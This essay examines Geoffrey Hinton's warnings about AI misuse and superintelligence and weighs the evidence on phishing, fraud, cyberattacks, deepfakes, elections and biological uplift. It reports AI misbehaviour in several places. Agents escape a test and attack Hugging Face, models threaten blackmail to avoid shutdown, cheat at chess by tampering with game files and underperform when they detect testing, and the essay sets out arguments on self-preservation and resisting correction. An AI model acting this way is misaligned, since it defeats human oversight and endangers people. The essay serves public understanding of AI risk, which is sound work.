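# Geoffrey Hinton's call to regulate AI misuse, and whether present misuse or superintelligence should drive policy

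## Hinton's call for regulation and the two kinds of risk he separates

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has publicly warned about where it may lead. In December 2024, when he collected a Nobel Prize, he gave two warnings. The first was that people would use AI to do harm, and that governments needed rules to stop them. The second was that AI more intelligent than people might one day take control. Hinton thinks both dangers need action. Many others who work on AI take only one of them seriously, or think the law should put one well ahead of the other, and this disagreement is behind much of the argument about how to regulate AI.

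Hinton was born in London in 1947, took his doctorate at Edinburgh and spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. He studies artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training a network on examples strengthens some connections and weakens others, and nobody writes out the rules the network ends up following. In the 1980s he and two colleagues devised the Boltzmann machine, which built on an earlier network by the physicist John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains that the machine can learn the characteristic elements of a type of data, then classify images or create new examples of the same type. The Academy gave Hopfield and Hinton the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this and related work.

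Hinton had resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported his interview with the *New York Times*, in which he said "It is hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing it. He also worried about fake text and images, and about jobs. His second warning was about control. He did not want companies to build larger systems "until they have understood whether they can control it".

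### What he said in December 2024

Hinton called for regulation in an interview on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, which Wylie (2024) covered on 27 December in *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’*. "We need regulations to stop people using it for bad things," Hinton said, adding that the political systems this would take did not seem to exist yet. He named no missing law or institution. He said AI had advanced much faster than he expected, and researchers had not had time to finish the work he thought necessary. In Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, an account of the same broadcast, he says that only government regulation can force the big companies to do more research on safety. So he wanted regulation both to stop misuse and to make companies do more safety research.

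He also compared AI to the industrial revolution. Machines then made human strength largely irrelevant for work such as digging ditches, and AI was now doing the same to ordinary human intelligence. Hinton feared that many people would lose their jobs while the rich took the benefit. The comparison fails when it comes to control. Machines that were merely stronger than people could never have taken over, because people were still more intelligent, but people would not have that advantage over machines more intelligent than they are. "We'll be the three-year-olds," he said, and the machines the grown-ups. He put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%.

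Three weeks earlier, in a Stockholm interview on 6 December, he had set out the two dangers more methodically. Asked to name the greatest risks of AI, he sorted them by who is in charge (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). In the short-term risks, "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it." In the longer-term risks, AI takes over.

Under the first heading, Hinton began by saying that AI would replace many jobs. Some people would grow rich from the higher productivity and the gap between rich and poor would widen, and he admitted that the remedy was unclear. He then turned to fake videos that corrupt elections, which he said people were already making, and to cyberattacks, above all phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). He said, without giving a source, that phishing had risen 1,200% over the previous year, and he thought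 AI language models were probably the main cause. He expected that designing a virus like Covid would soon be fairly easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". In his view, developers make this worse when they release a model with *open weights*, which means publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run and alter it.

He ended by discussing bias. A model trained on parole decisions that favoured white prisoners over black ones will also favour white prisoners. Hinton was less worried about this than others are. He argued that engineers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when they notice someone measuring them. He proposed aiming for a system much less biased than the one it replaces, rather than one with no bias at all.

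Hinton's second category contains one risk, that AI will take over. He said that leading researchers disagree about when AI will become more intelligent than people, but almost all agree that it will. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of this happening between four and 19 years from then, or between about 2028 and 2043. He declined to predict what would follow, and said that anyone sure that all would be fine, or that AI would inevitably take over, was crazy. Because nobody knows whether people can stay in control of something more intelligent than themselves, he recommended that researchers start finding out.

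Four days later Hinton (2024), in *Banquet speech*, repeated the division and made a different request for each kind of risk. His short-term list had changed somewhat and now included online echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and, in the near future, weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, alongside phishing and new viruses. He said all of these required "urgent and forceful attention from governments and international organizations". For the existential threat he asked for research on how to stop digital beings from wanting to take control. Hinton did not limit regulation to the short-term risks, however. In the same speech he said that companies pursuing short-term profit would not make safety their top priority, and by the end of the month he wanted regulation to force the research. By September 2026, Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains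 how humanity could end*, he was asking for independent evaluators to test AI models on the government's behalf.

### What counts as misuse, and what does not

Hinton uses the word "misuse" very broadly. An employer who replaces clerks with AI is not misusing it, since the software does what the employer bought it to do. An official who relies on a biased parole model may only want to be fair. Neither has to intend harm, so a law against harmful purposes would not cover them.

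*Misuse* here means harm that people do by deliberately using an AI system for a harmful purpose. *Harm from ordinary use* is harm that AI causes when people use it as intended, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. *Present harms* are harms of either kind that are already happening, such as phishing with AI. An epidemic from a virus that someone designed with AI would be misuse but is not a present harm, because it has not happened.

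More than 100 independent experts made a similar distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers published in February 2026. They separate malicious use, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as intentional harm, from "systemic risks" that arise when a whole society adopts AI, which include effects on jobs. Hinton's own examples from December 2024 sort as follows.

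| Danger Hinton named | His heading | Must someone intend the harm? | More exact term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos that corrupt elections | Short-term | Yes | Misuse |
| Phishing and other cyberattacks | Short-term | Yes | Misuse |
| New viruses | Short-term | Yes | Misuse |
| Surveillance by authoritarian governments | Short-term | Yes | Misuse, though the government would deny it |
| Weapons that decide whom to kill | Short-term | Usually | Misuse, though armies would dispute it |
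| Lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor | Short-term | No | Harm from ordinary use |
| Biased decisions, for example on parole | Short-term | No | Harm from ordinary use |
| Echo chambers | Short-term | No | Harm from ordinary use |
| AI taking over | Longer-term | No | Loss of control |

Surveillance and weapons fit the scheme badly. A state that watches its citizens uses the system as its maker designed it to be used, and does not regard its purpose as harmful. Calling this misuse means judging that purpose, and someone needs the authority to do so.

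Public debate tends to confuse three further terms. The first, *superintelligence*, is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. This is a higher level of ability than the "smarter than us" of Hinton's forecast. Nobody had built it by November 2026, when Kennedy (2026) interviewed Hinton for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. But Hinton thought AI was close to a stage on the way to superintelligence, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

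*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and engineers then stopped it, the incident would therefore not qualify. Ma describes such a case, a coordinated attack in July 2026 by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The report's experts had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025.

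*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. The term describes how bad and how lasting an outcome is, whatever caused it, so misuse that produced a terrible enough engineered virus would also be an existential risk. Loss of control need not end in extinction. Hinton has suggested that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people because that is how to get things done. People might live through that, but if they could never regain control, the loss might itself count as a permanent catastrophe.

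### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Hinton separates the dangers of AI by when he expects them, as most writers on the subject do when they speak of near-term and long-term risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object to both labels. They argue that bias and inequality are not especially near-term, because they will persist for the foreseeable future, and that the label can imply that the people who study them are short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the people who use it sound farsighted, and it may well be wrong, since AI that people cannot control could do serious harm within a decade.

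Some researchers' timelines have since shortened to less than a decade. In October 2026 Hinton said that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the beings they were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). A month later, at a public lecture in Toronto, he conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke after him, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). These are the judgements of two well-placed people, and many of their colleagues disagree. But if they are right, the "long-term" danger could arrive while courts are still hearing "near-term" cases about biased hiring software.

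The labels also combine properties that can vary independently. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) distinguishes when a problem arises, how capable the technology must be to cause it, how severe it is and how long its consequences last. A virus that someone designs with AI next year might need no superintelligence, yet could have consequences for generations. It does not fit fully into either group, and researchers who think in two groups may neglect it. The labels can also do social harm, which *Bridging the Gap* (2021) describes as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy: if people working on AI policy believe that their field has split in two, it may do so.

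### Likelihood and priority

The split became obvious in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). More than 30,000 people signed the letter, though Hinton did not. Other researchers who study AI's harms objected that it gave speculative risks too much attention and overlooked damage the industry was already doing.

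That objection combines a claim about likelihood with a claim about priority, which Bristow and colleagues treat as separate sources of disagreement. People differ over how probable uncontrollable AI is. Whatever their estimate, some want above all to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others would first help those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Someone who thinks a takeover improbable may still want a law against it because nobody could undo a takeover, while someone who thinks it quite probable may doubt that any law drafted today would prevent it.

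Hinton thinks the chance of AI taking control is significant. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he accepts that experts are guessing at the odds. Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias and other social harms, consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as "not grounded on science". In Constantin's account, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This does not really answer Huang's question about where the number came from. It is a reason to prioritize the risk even if the true figure is a good deal lower, though not if it is close to zero.

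Those who want superintelligence to shape law argue that there would be no second chance after a takeover, so governments must have rules in place before anyone builds such a system, and must write them on incomplete evidence. Those who put present harms first reply that law should deal with harms that already have victims, many of them in marginalised communities. They often add the *distraction argument*, that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts talent and funding among those resources.

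Many people fit neither description. Huang rejects Hinton's forecast, but he has also said that laboratories without control of their AI should not release it. In his banquet speech, Hinton asked governments to act on surveillance and phishing before he mentioned superintelligence.

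## How people misuse AI and how much harm has been measured

Hinton wanted urgent action on misuse partly because he thought it was already doing damage. But his list mixed things that had happened, such as phishing with AI, with things he only expected, such as an engineered virus. The evidence for them comes in three grades. *Documented harm* is recorded harm to people, such as financial loss or abuse. *Demonstrated capability* means that an AI system, or a person using one, succeeded in a test at a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. A *forecast* is a judgement about what people will do with AI later.

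Different grades of evidence are easily confused. An experiment in which AI writes persuasive phishing emails shows what AI can do, but nobody in the experiment loses money. Documented losses show that crimes took place, but those crimes might have succeeded without AI, since criminals were cheating people long before chatbots existed.

### Did phishing rise 1,200% in a year?

AI makes it easier to write phishing messages that look as if they came from a bank, a colleague or a boss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how chatbots quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive. AI can also research the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an email that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a specific target, using a profile that AI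 had also written. The sender still has to get the message past spam filters, persuade the reader to act on it and move the money before a bank freezes it. In 2025 the FBI and its partner banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take in 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds.

Hinton's evidence that AI had made phishing worse was one unsourced figure, a 1,200% rise in 2023, which appears in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. It closely matches a figure from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells email security. SlashNext announced in October 2023 that malicious phishing messages had increased by 1,265%, or almost 14-fold, between the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the third quarter of 2023.

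SlashNext counted messages that its own systems identified as malicious in email, on phones and in web browsers. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that the company did not disclose how many messages it had examined. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from criminals sending more malicious messages and how much came from SlashNext checking more messages.

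The evidence that AI caused the rise is even weaker. SlashNext's researchers had found criminals using chatbots, and its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said it was "not a coincidence" that the increase followed ChatGPT's launch. But the company, which was selling an AI product to stop the messages, did not estimate how many of them AI had written.

An independent count for the same months shows a far smaller change than a 1,200% rise. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the fake websites that phishing messages lead to. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) records 999,956 of them. For the last quarter of 2022, APWG published two different totals, 1,350,037 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* and 888,585 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023*. The number of phishing sites therefore either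 fell by about a quarter or rose by about an eighth, depending on which total is used.

Reports of phishing emails to APWG dipped between the second and third quarters of 2023, and the number of distinct subject lines fell from more than 40,000 a month early in the year to about 32,000. Both should have risen if criminals had been using chatbots on a large scale to send thousands of new emails that all led to one old website.

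More recent figures also depend heavily on what people count. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw a 1,380% increase in early 2026, but the figure covers only one technique, which gets around the checks websites use to confirm a user's identity.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashNext | Malicious messages its systems detected | Last quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2023 | Up 1,265% |
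| APWG | Phishing websites | Same | Down 26% or up 13%, depending on the starting figure |
| FBI | Complaints about phishing and spoofing | 2023 to 2025 | Down 36% |
| FBI | Money lost in those complaints | 2023 to 2025 | Up about 1,050% |
| Huntress, in Axios | One phishing technique | Second half of 2025 to first four months of 2026 | Up 1,380% |

In the two FBI rows, phishing complaints were lower in 2025 than in 2023, but reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to more than $1,100. AI may well have made phishing messages more convincing, which would produce this pattern, but so would a few very large thefts or a change in which victims file complaints.

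AI-written phishing is growing. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) describes a 14-fold increase late in 2025, in a study of more than 50 million real and simulated attacks. But criminals could switch to writing their messages with AI without sending any more of them. Hinton's number is best read as one vendor's count of its own detections. He thought AI was probably the main cause, which was a reasonable guess, but that number isn't enough to confirm it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more cautiously that AI has very likely contributed to the recent growth in phishing.

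### What AI fraud costs

The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes this as the bureau's first direct count of crime with AI. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts all losses reported to the bureau that year at $20.877 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI account for about 4% of the losses.

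Most of this money was lost to investment scams, in which criminals persuade people to put their savings into something worthless or non-existent. iTnews reports losses of $632 million from investment scams with a confirmed link to AI, out of $8.6 billion from all investment scams. Businesses lost more than $30 million to fake-boss emails that used AI, about 1% of their losses to all fake-boss emails. Victims also reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller clones a relative's voice and pretends to be in trouble.

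The FBI acknowledges that these totals could be too low. A victim who never realises that a voice or photograph was fake will not mention AI in the complaint. The totals could also overstate the harm AI caused, because the FBI counts complaints in which AI played some part, and a complaint form can establish little more than that. A romance scammer who uses a chatbot might have written the messages by hand in 2019 and taken the same money.

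Even so, this is the firmest evidence of harm from AI misuse that anyone has measured in dollars. Victims, mostly in one country, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in one year. That is serious, but it is a small part of online crime, most of which still doesn't involve AI, as far as victims can tell.

### Cyberattacks

AI reduces the technical skill needed to break into a computer network, which intruders usually do to steal data, demand a ransom or put the system out of action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI is particularly good at finding weaknesses in software and writing malicious code. In the final of a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, one AI system working by itself found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. Performance was still uneven, and another system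 that finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students then failed to solve a single problem in a professional one.

Criminals and governments now use these abilities outside the laboratory. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools to people who could not have written them. Groups linked to governments have used AI to study publicly known weaknesses and to write parts of their tools. In November 2025, one AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the important decisions.

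Much of this evidence comes from threat reports that AI companies publish about their own users. The companies can see what people type into their systems, which police and victims cannot, so the reports are good evidence that misuse happens. However, they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a company chooses which cases to make public and cannot see what people do with a rival's model, or with an open-weights model on a private computer.

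At the end of 2025, the main limit on attackers was that AI could not reliably carry out a long operation. It lost track of what it had done, issued irrelevant commands and got stuck on simple errors until a person helped. No one had reported a real attack that AI had carried out alone. That limit has probably weakened since. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Because the agents had escaped, the incident was not misuse, but it suggests what a criminal with similar agents might manage.

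It is much harder to establish whether AI has made cyberattacks more common or more damaging overall. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, on industrial organisations in a year. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose far less, from 3,156 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Such counts can also depend on how well attacks are detected and how willing victims are to report them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords seems limited and probably matters less than other causes, though some attackers probably wouldn't have tried without it.

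Defenders use the same tools. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in a widely used database program, the kind that can let an attacker take over a computer. An AI system that finds such flaws helps whoever acts on them first, so it is hard to predict whether better AI will make networks safer. It is also hard to ban AI help for hackers without banning it for defenders.

### Fake voices and videos

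A fraudster who fakes a voice or face wants the victim to trust it for a few minutes. Mimicry used to take talent or a studio, and AI has made it much easier. In one experiment, people took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people chatted with OpenAI's model GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's in 77% of cases. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem to be easier to spot than text or sound alone, so fake phone calls may for now be more dangerous than the fake videos Hinton singled out.

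Warnings help viewers spot AI-generated videos only a little. When researchers labelled such videos, the rate at which viewers correctly identified them rose from 10.7% to 21.6%.

People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, most often of women and girls. This harm is better documented than election interference, although neither of Hinton's lists from December 2024 includes it. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that 96% of deepfake videos (realistic fakes of real people) are pornographic. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Schools report pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates. Many image generators refuse such requests, but users can get around the refusals or find a tool that doesn't refuse. Teaching the public to recognise fakes would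 not help these victims much, because the images do harm even when everybody knows they are fake.

Nobody knows how common this abuse is. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which grow when journalists pay more attention as well as when abuse increases. Victims may also be too ashamed to come forward.

### Elections

A party or foreign government might make the election fakes Hinton warned about to convince voters of something false, or to make them distrust everything and stay at home. AI lets such groups make more fakes for less money.

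Large experiments leave little doubt that such material can persuade people. In a study with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI-written policy arguments changed opinions by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. But participants read text that researchers gave them and then reported their opinions, so these studies don't measure how seeing a video among hundreds of other posts affects people's votes.

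The effects look much smaller outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media counted as AI-generated. This is probably because distributing propaganda is harder than writing it, and AI does little to make distribution easier. Voters also hear opposing arguments, and they have more reason to be careful about their real political views than about a survey answer.

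The 1% figure could be too low, because the count of flagged content may have missed convincing fakes. Security companies and European officials also report that propagandists are increasingly using AI. A single fake released on the eve of a close vote could matter more than thousands of posts that nobody reads, and an average would not reveal its effect. Hinton was right that people already make political fakes. Experiments on persuasion support his stronger claim that these fakes corrupt elections, but there is very little evidence from elections themselves.

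### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

In his banquet speech, Hinton also named mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, but there are few measurements of the harm from either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malicious use into fake content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It has no chapter on surveillance or autonomous weapons because it narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose AI. It also dropped privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

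Governments that watch their populations have long collected more camera footage and intercepted messages than officials could go through. AI can match faces and summarise conversations, so a government can now watch everybody, looking for who meets whom and who might cause trouble, without a huge staff. It still needs access to the data and police who will act on the results, but the AI's mistakes won't limit a government that doesn't care about arresting the wrong people.

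Armies have different reasons for using AI. They may want a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, a weapon that reacts faster than a person, or a way for one soldier to control fifty machines. AI takes over identifying the target and, in a fully autonomous weapon, deciding whether to fire. Reliability is the main obstacle, since a system that works on a test range may fail in smoke, in bad weather or against an enemy who has learned to deceive it.

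Government surveillance and autonomous weapons don't leave the kind of record that fraud does. A fraud victim can see that money is missing and complain to the FBI. Someone whose own government reads their messages may never find out, and the office that should take their complaint may be part of that government. After a drone strike, only the army that launched it may know whether a person or a program chose the target. We therefore can't judge how much harm these uses do from the lack of figures. Anyone who ranks misuse by documented losses will put phishing first and may leave out misuse by the most powerful actors.

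### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Hinton's most alarming example of misuse was a lone attacker with an engineered virus. The attacker would have to learn how to make or obtain a dangerous pathogen, get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the result. AI helps mainly with the learning. It can collect scattered information, explain it to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. On written questions about troubleshooting experiments, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that this result left open whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them.

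Researchers call the difference that AI makes to a person's performance *uplift*. They usually measure it by giving one group AI and the internet, giving another the internet alone, and setting both the same harmless task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, lists two of the first such studies, both from 2024. A randomised exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts each found no significant difference. By 2025, Anthropic's trials had found an uplift of 2.53 times for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released that model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help.

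Two larger studies followed in February 2026, and they seem at first to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and *in silico* means on a computer.) Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had completed four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

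The result is a little less striking because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and because the participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. On the other hand, the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got better results from them. Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

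All of this happened at a desk, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They asked both groups to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus, giving them goals but no instructions. The AI models had their safety filters switched off, so refusals could not explain a poor result.

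Only four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, and the difference is not statistically significant. Participants with AI often got wrong technical details from the models, and their belief that AI was helping them declined over the eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect of AI. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of them succeeded at nearly every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which seems right.

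Together, the two studies suggest that mid-2025 AI improved novices' knowledge much more than their ability to apply it in hands-on work. However, the figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such estimates directly. The review also explains why tests on novices may miss the greater danger. A lone attacker gains information and advice but still lacks skill and equipment. An organised group can combine its members' skills to turn the same information into something that works. A government programme may gain proportionally less because it already has experts, but even a small improvement matters more in a well-equipped laboratory.

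*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects developers' 2026 assessments of newer models and finds the evidence of biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across stages of the work. In one assessment, the developer called the uplift "modest". In another, the developer found it "less clear" that a more dangerous level of ability could be ruled out. In a third, no plan was both much better because of AI and likely to succeed. The same paper warns that all such tests may understate a model's ability, because recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then perform worse than they can.

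In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small trial comparing the help novices got from its new model, Beam, with the help they got from an existing model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The novices had to draw up a plan for a dangerous virus, and did no laboratory work. Their plans scored lower with Beam, though the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison tests whether releasing one more model would add to the danger. A release can add nothing even when the models already available are dangerous, so a series of such results would not show that the public is safe.

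Specialised AI models that scientists use to design proteins and other biological material could also be misused. In one experiment, such a model produced a working design for a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria and cannot infect people. According to surveys in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and 23% of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse. Most of that 23% were fully open for anyone to download. Biological AI tools used to require expertise, but developers are now adding chat interfaces that let beginners operate them.

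### Misuse that is still a forecast

No virus designed with AI has yet caused an epidemic. Hinton predicted in 2024 that designing one would soon be fairly easy. Studies since then suggest that AI can help with the knowledge required, but there is little evidence so far that a lone beginner could do the laboratory work. The laboratory studies used models from mid-2025, and those on the market in December 2026 are far more capable. The same novices might do much better today, or they might fail again if what they lacked was hands-on practice.

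A policy that addressed only documented harm would therefore exclude biological misuse along with superintelligence, even though people commit biological misuse just as they commit phishing or fraud. A government that requires safeguards against engineered viruses has already decided to act before there are any victims, so it would need a reason other than the lack of documented harm to refuse to act on superintelligence.

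Natural epidemics have shown that a virus can kill millions of people, and researchers can test how much AI helps with each step towards making one. They cannot test a superintelligence, because none exists, but they can look for warning signs in today's AI systems, including the agents that have already broken out of tests.

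## Why Hinton thinks superintelligence needs attention now

Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so Hinton argues from how present AI works. He thinks digital systems will overtake people because they can pool what they learn. He expects any capable system with a goal to work out that staying in operation and gaining control would help it succeed. People have almost no experience of controlling something more intelligent than themselves, and no one knows how to make it care about them. If he is right, researchers have to solve these problems before anyone builds a superintelligence, and they may not have long.

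### Why digital AI could overtake people

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can copy those numbers onto a thousand machines, and each will run exactly the same model. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a digital model "immortal" because it can survive the loss of any computer it runs on. A person's knowledge, however, depends on the particular neurons of one brain. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that a computation tied to a single piece of hardware "dies with the hardware".

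Copying also makes learning faster. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each study different documents. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, the system averages the changes, and every copy adopts the result, so each learns something from all thousand sets of documents. Hinton described this averaging in a May 2023 lecture, which DigitalRosh's *Two Paths to Intelligence* summarises. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is slower. Hinton told The New Yorker that AI systems can "communicate knowledge between one another much better than we can".

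Brains are still better than language models at learning from limited experience, and nobody knows how they do it. In an October 2025 interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, while the biggest language models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples.

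Developers may run short of good text to train on, but Hinton expects AI to generate its own training material. The chess program AlphaZero already does this by playing against itself. When a move that looked good keeps leading to defeat, the program adjusts the network that suggested it. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 talk in which Hinton argued that a language model could learn in a similar way, by reasoning from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another and then correcting the inconsistency. This should work well in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but it is less certain to work in history or politics, because a contradiction shows that one of two beliefs is false without showing which.

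The pooling argument also has a limit. Copies pool what they learn during training, but a released chatbot's weights usually stay fixed, so what one copy picks up in a conversation does not spread to the others. Even so, pooling is a reason to expect AI to keep gaining on people, who cannot merge what they know. Hinton regrets not thinking about this sooner. For most of his career, he assumed superintelligence was a long way off.

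### Goals that lead to other goals

A more intelligent system could be dangerous without hating people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that intelligent AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. An agent told to run a factory efficiently cannot do so once it is switched off, and it could do more with a bigger budget and fewer people to overrule it. The same is true of nearly any other task.

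Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same useful intermediate goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals unchanged among these. An agent trying to keep its present goals would resist correction, because it would stop working towards them if they were changed.

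This matters mainly because people cannot say exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Hinton's version, which Ma reports, is an AI agent that has to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent might decide to get rid of people, while a really intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

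Hinton therefore accepts that greater intelligence could cure this kind of misunderstanding. He worries that an agent may understand what people want and still not care. At present, he says, AI agents mainly aim to achieve whatever goal someone gives them, and human well-being comes second.

Safety tests have produced some evidence of such behaviour. "We've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off," Hinton said in September 2026, according to Wood. Rogelberg mentions a study in which AI models cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Tests like these show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

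### The mother and the baby

Hinton often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he offers only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. Even there, he says, the two differ little in intelligence, and evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that ...". The baby gets its way because its mother cares what happens to it, not because it can outwit or force her. By November 2026, Field reports, he was comparing human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and he thought the gap in intelligence could be much greater than that.

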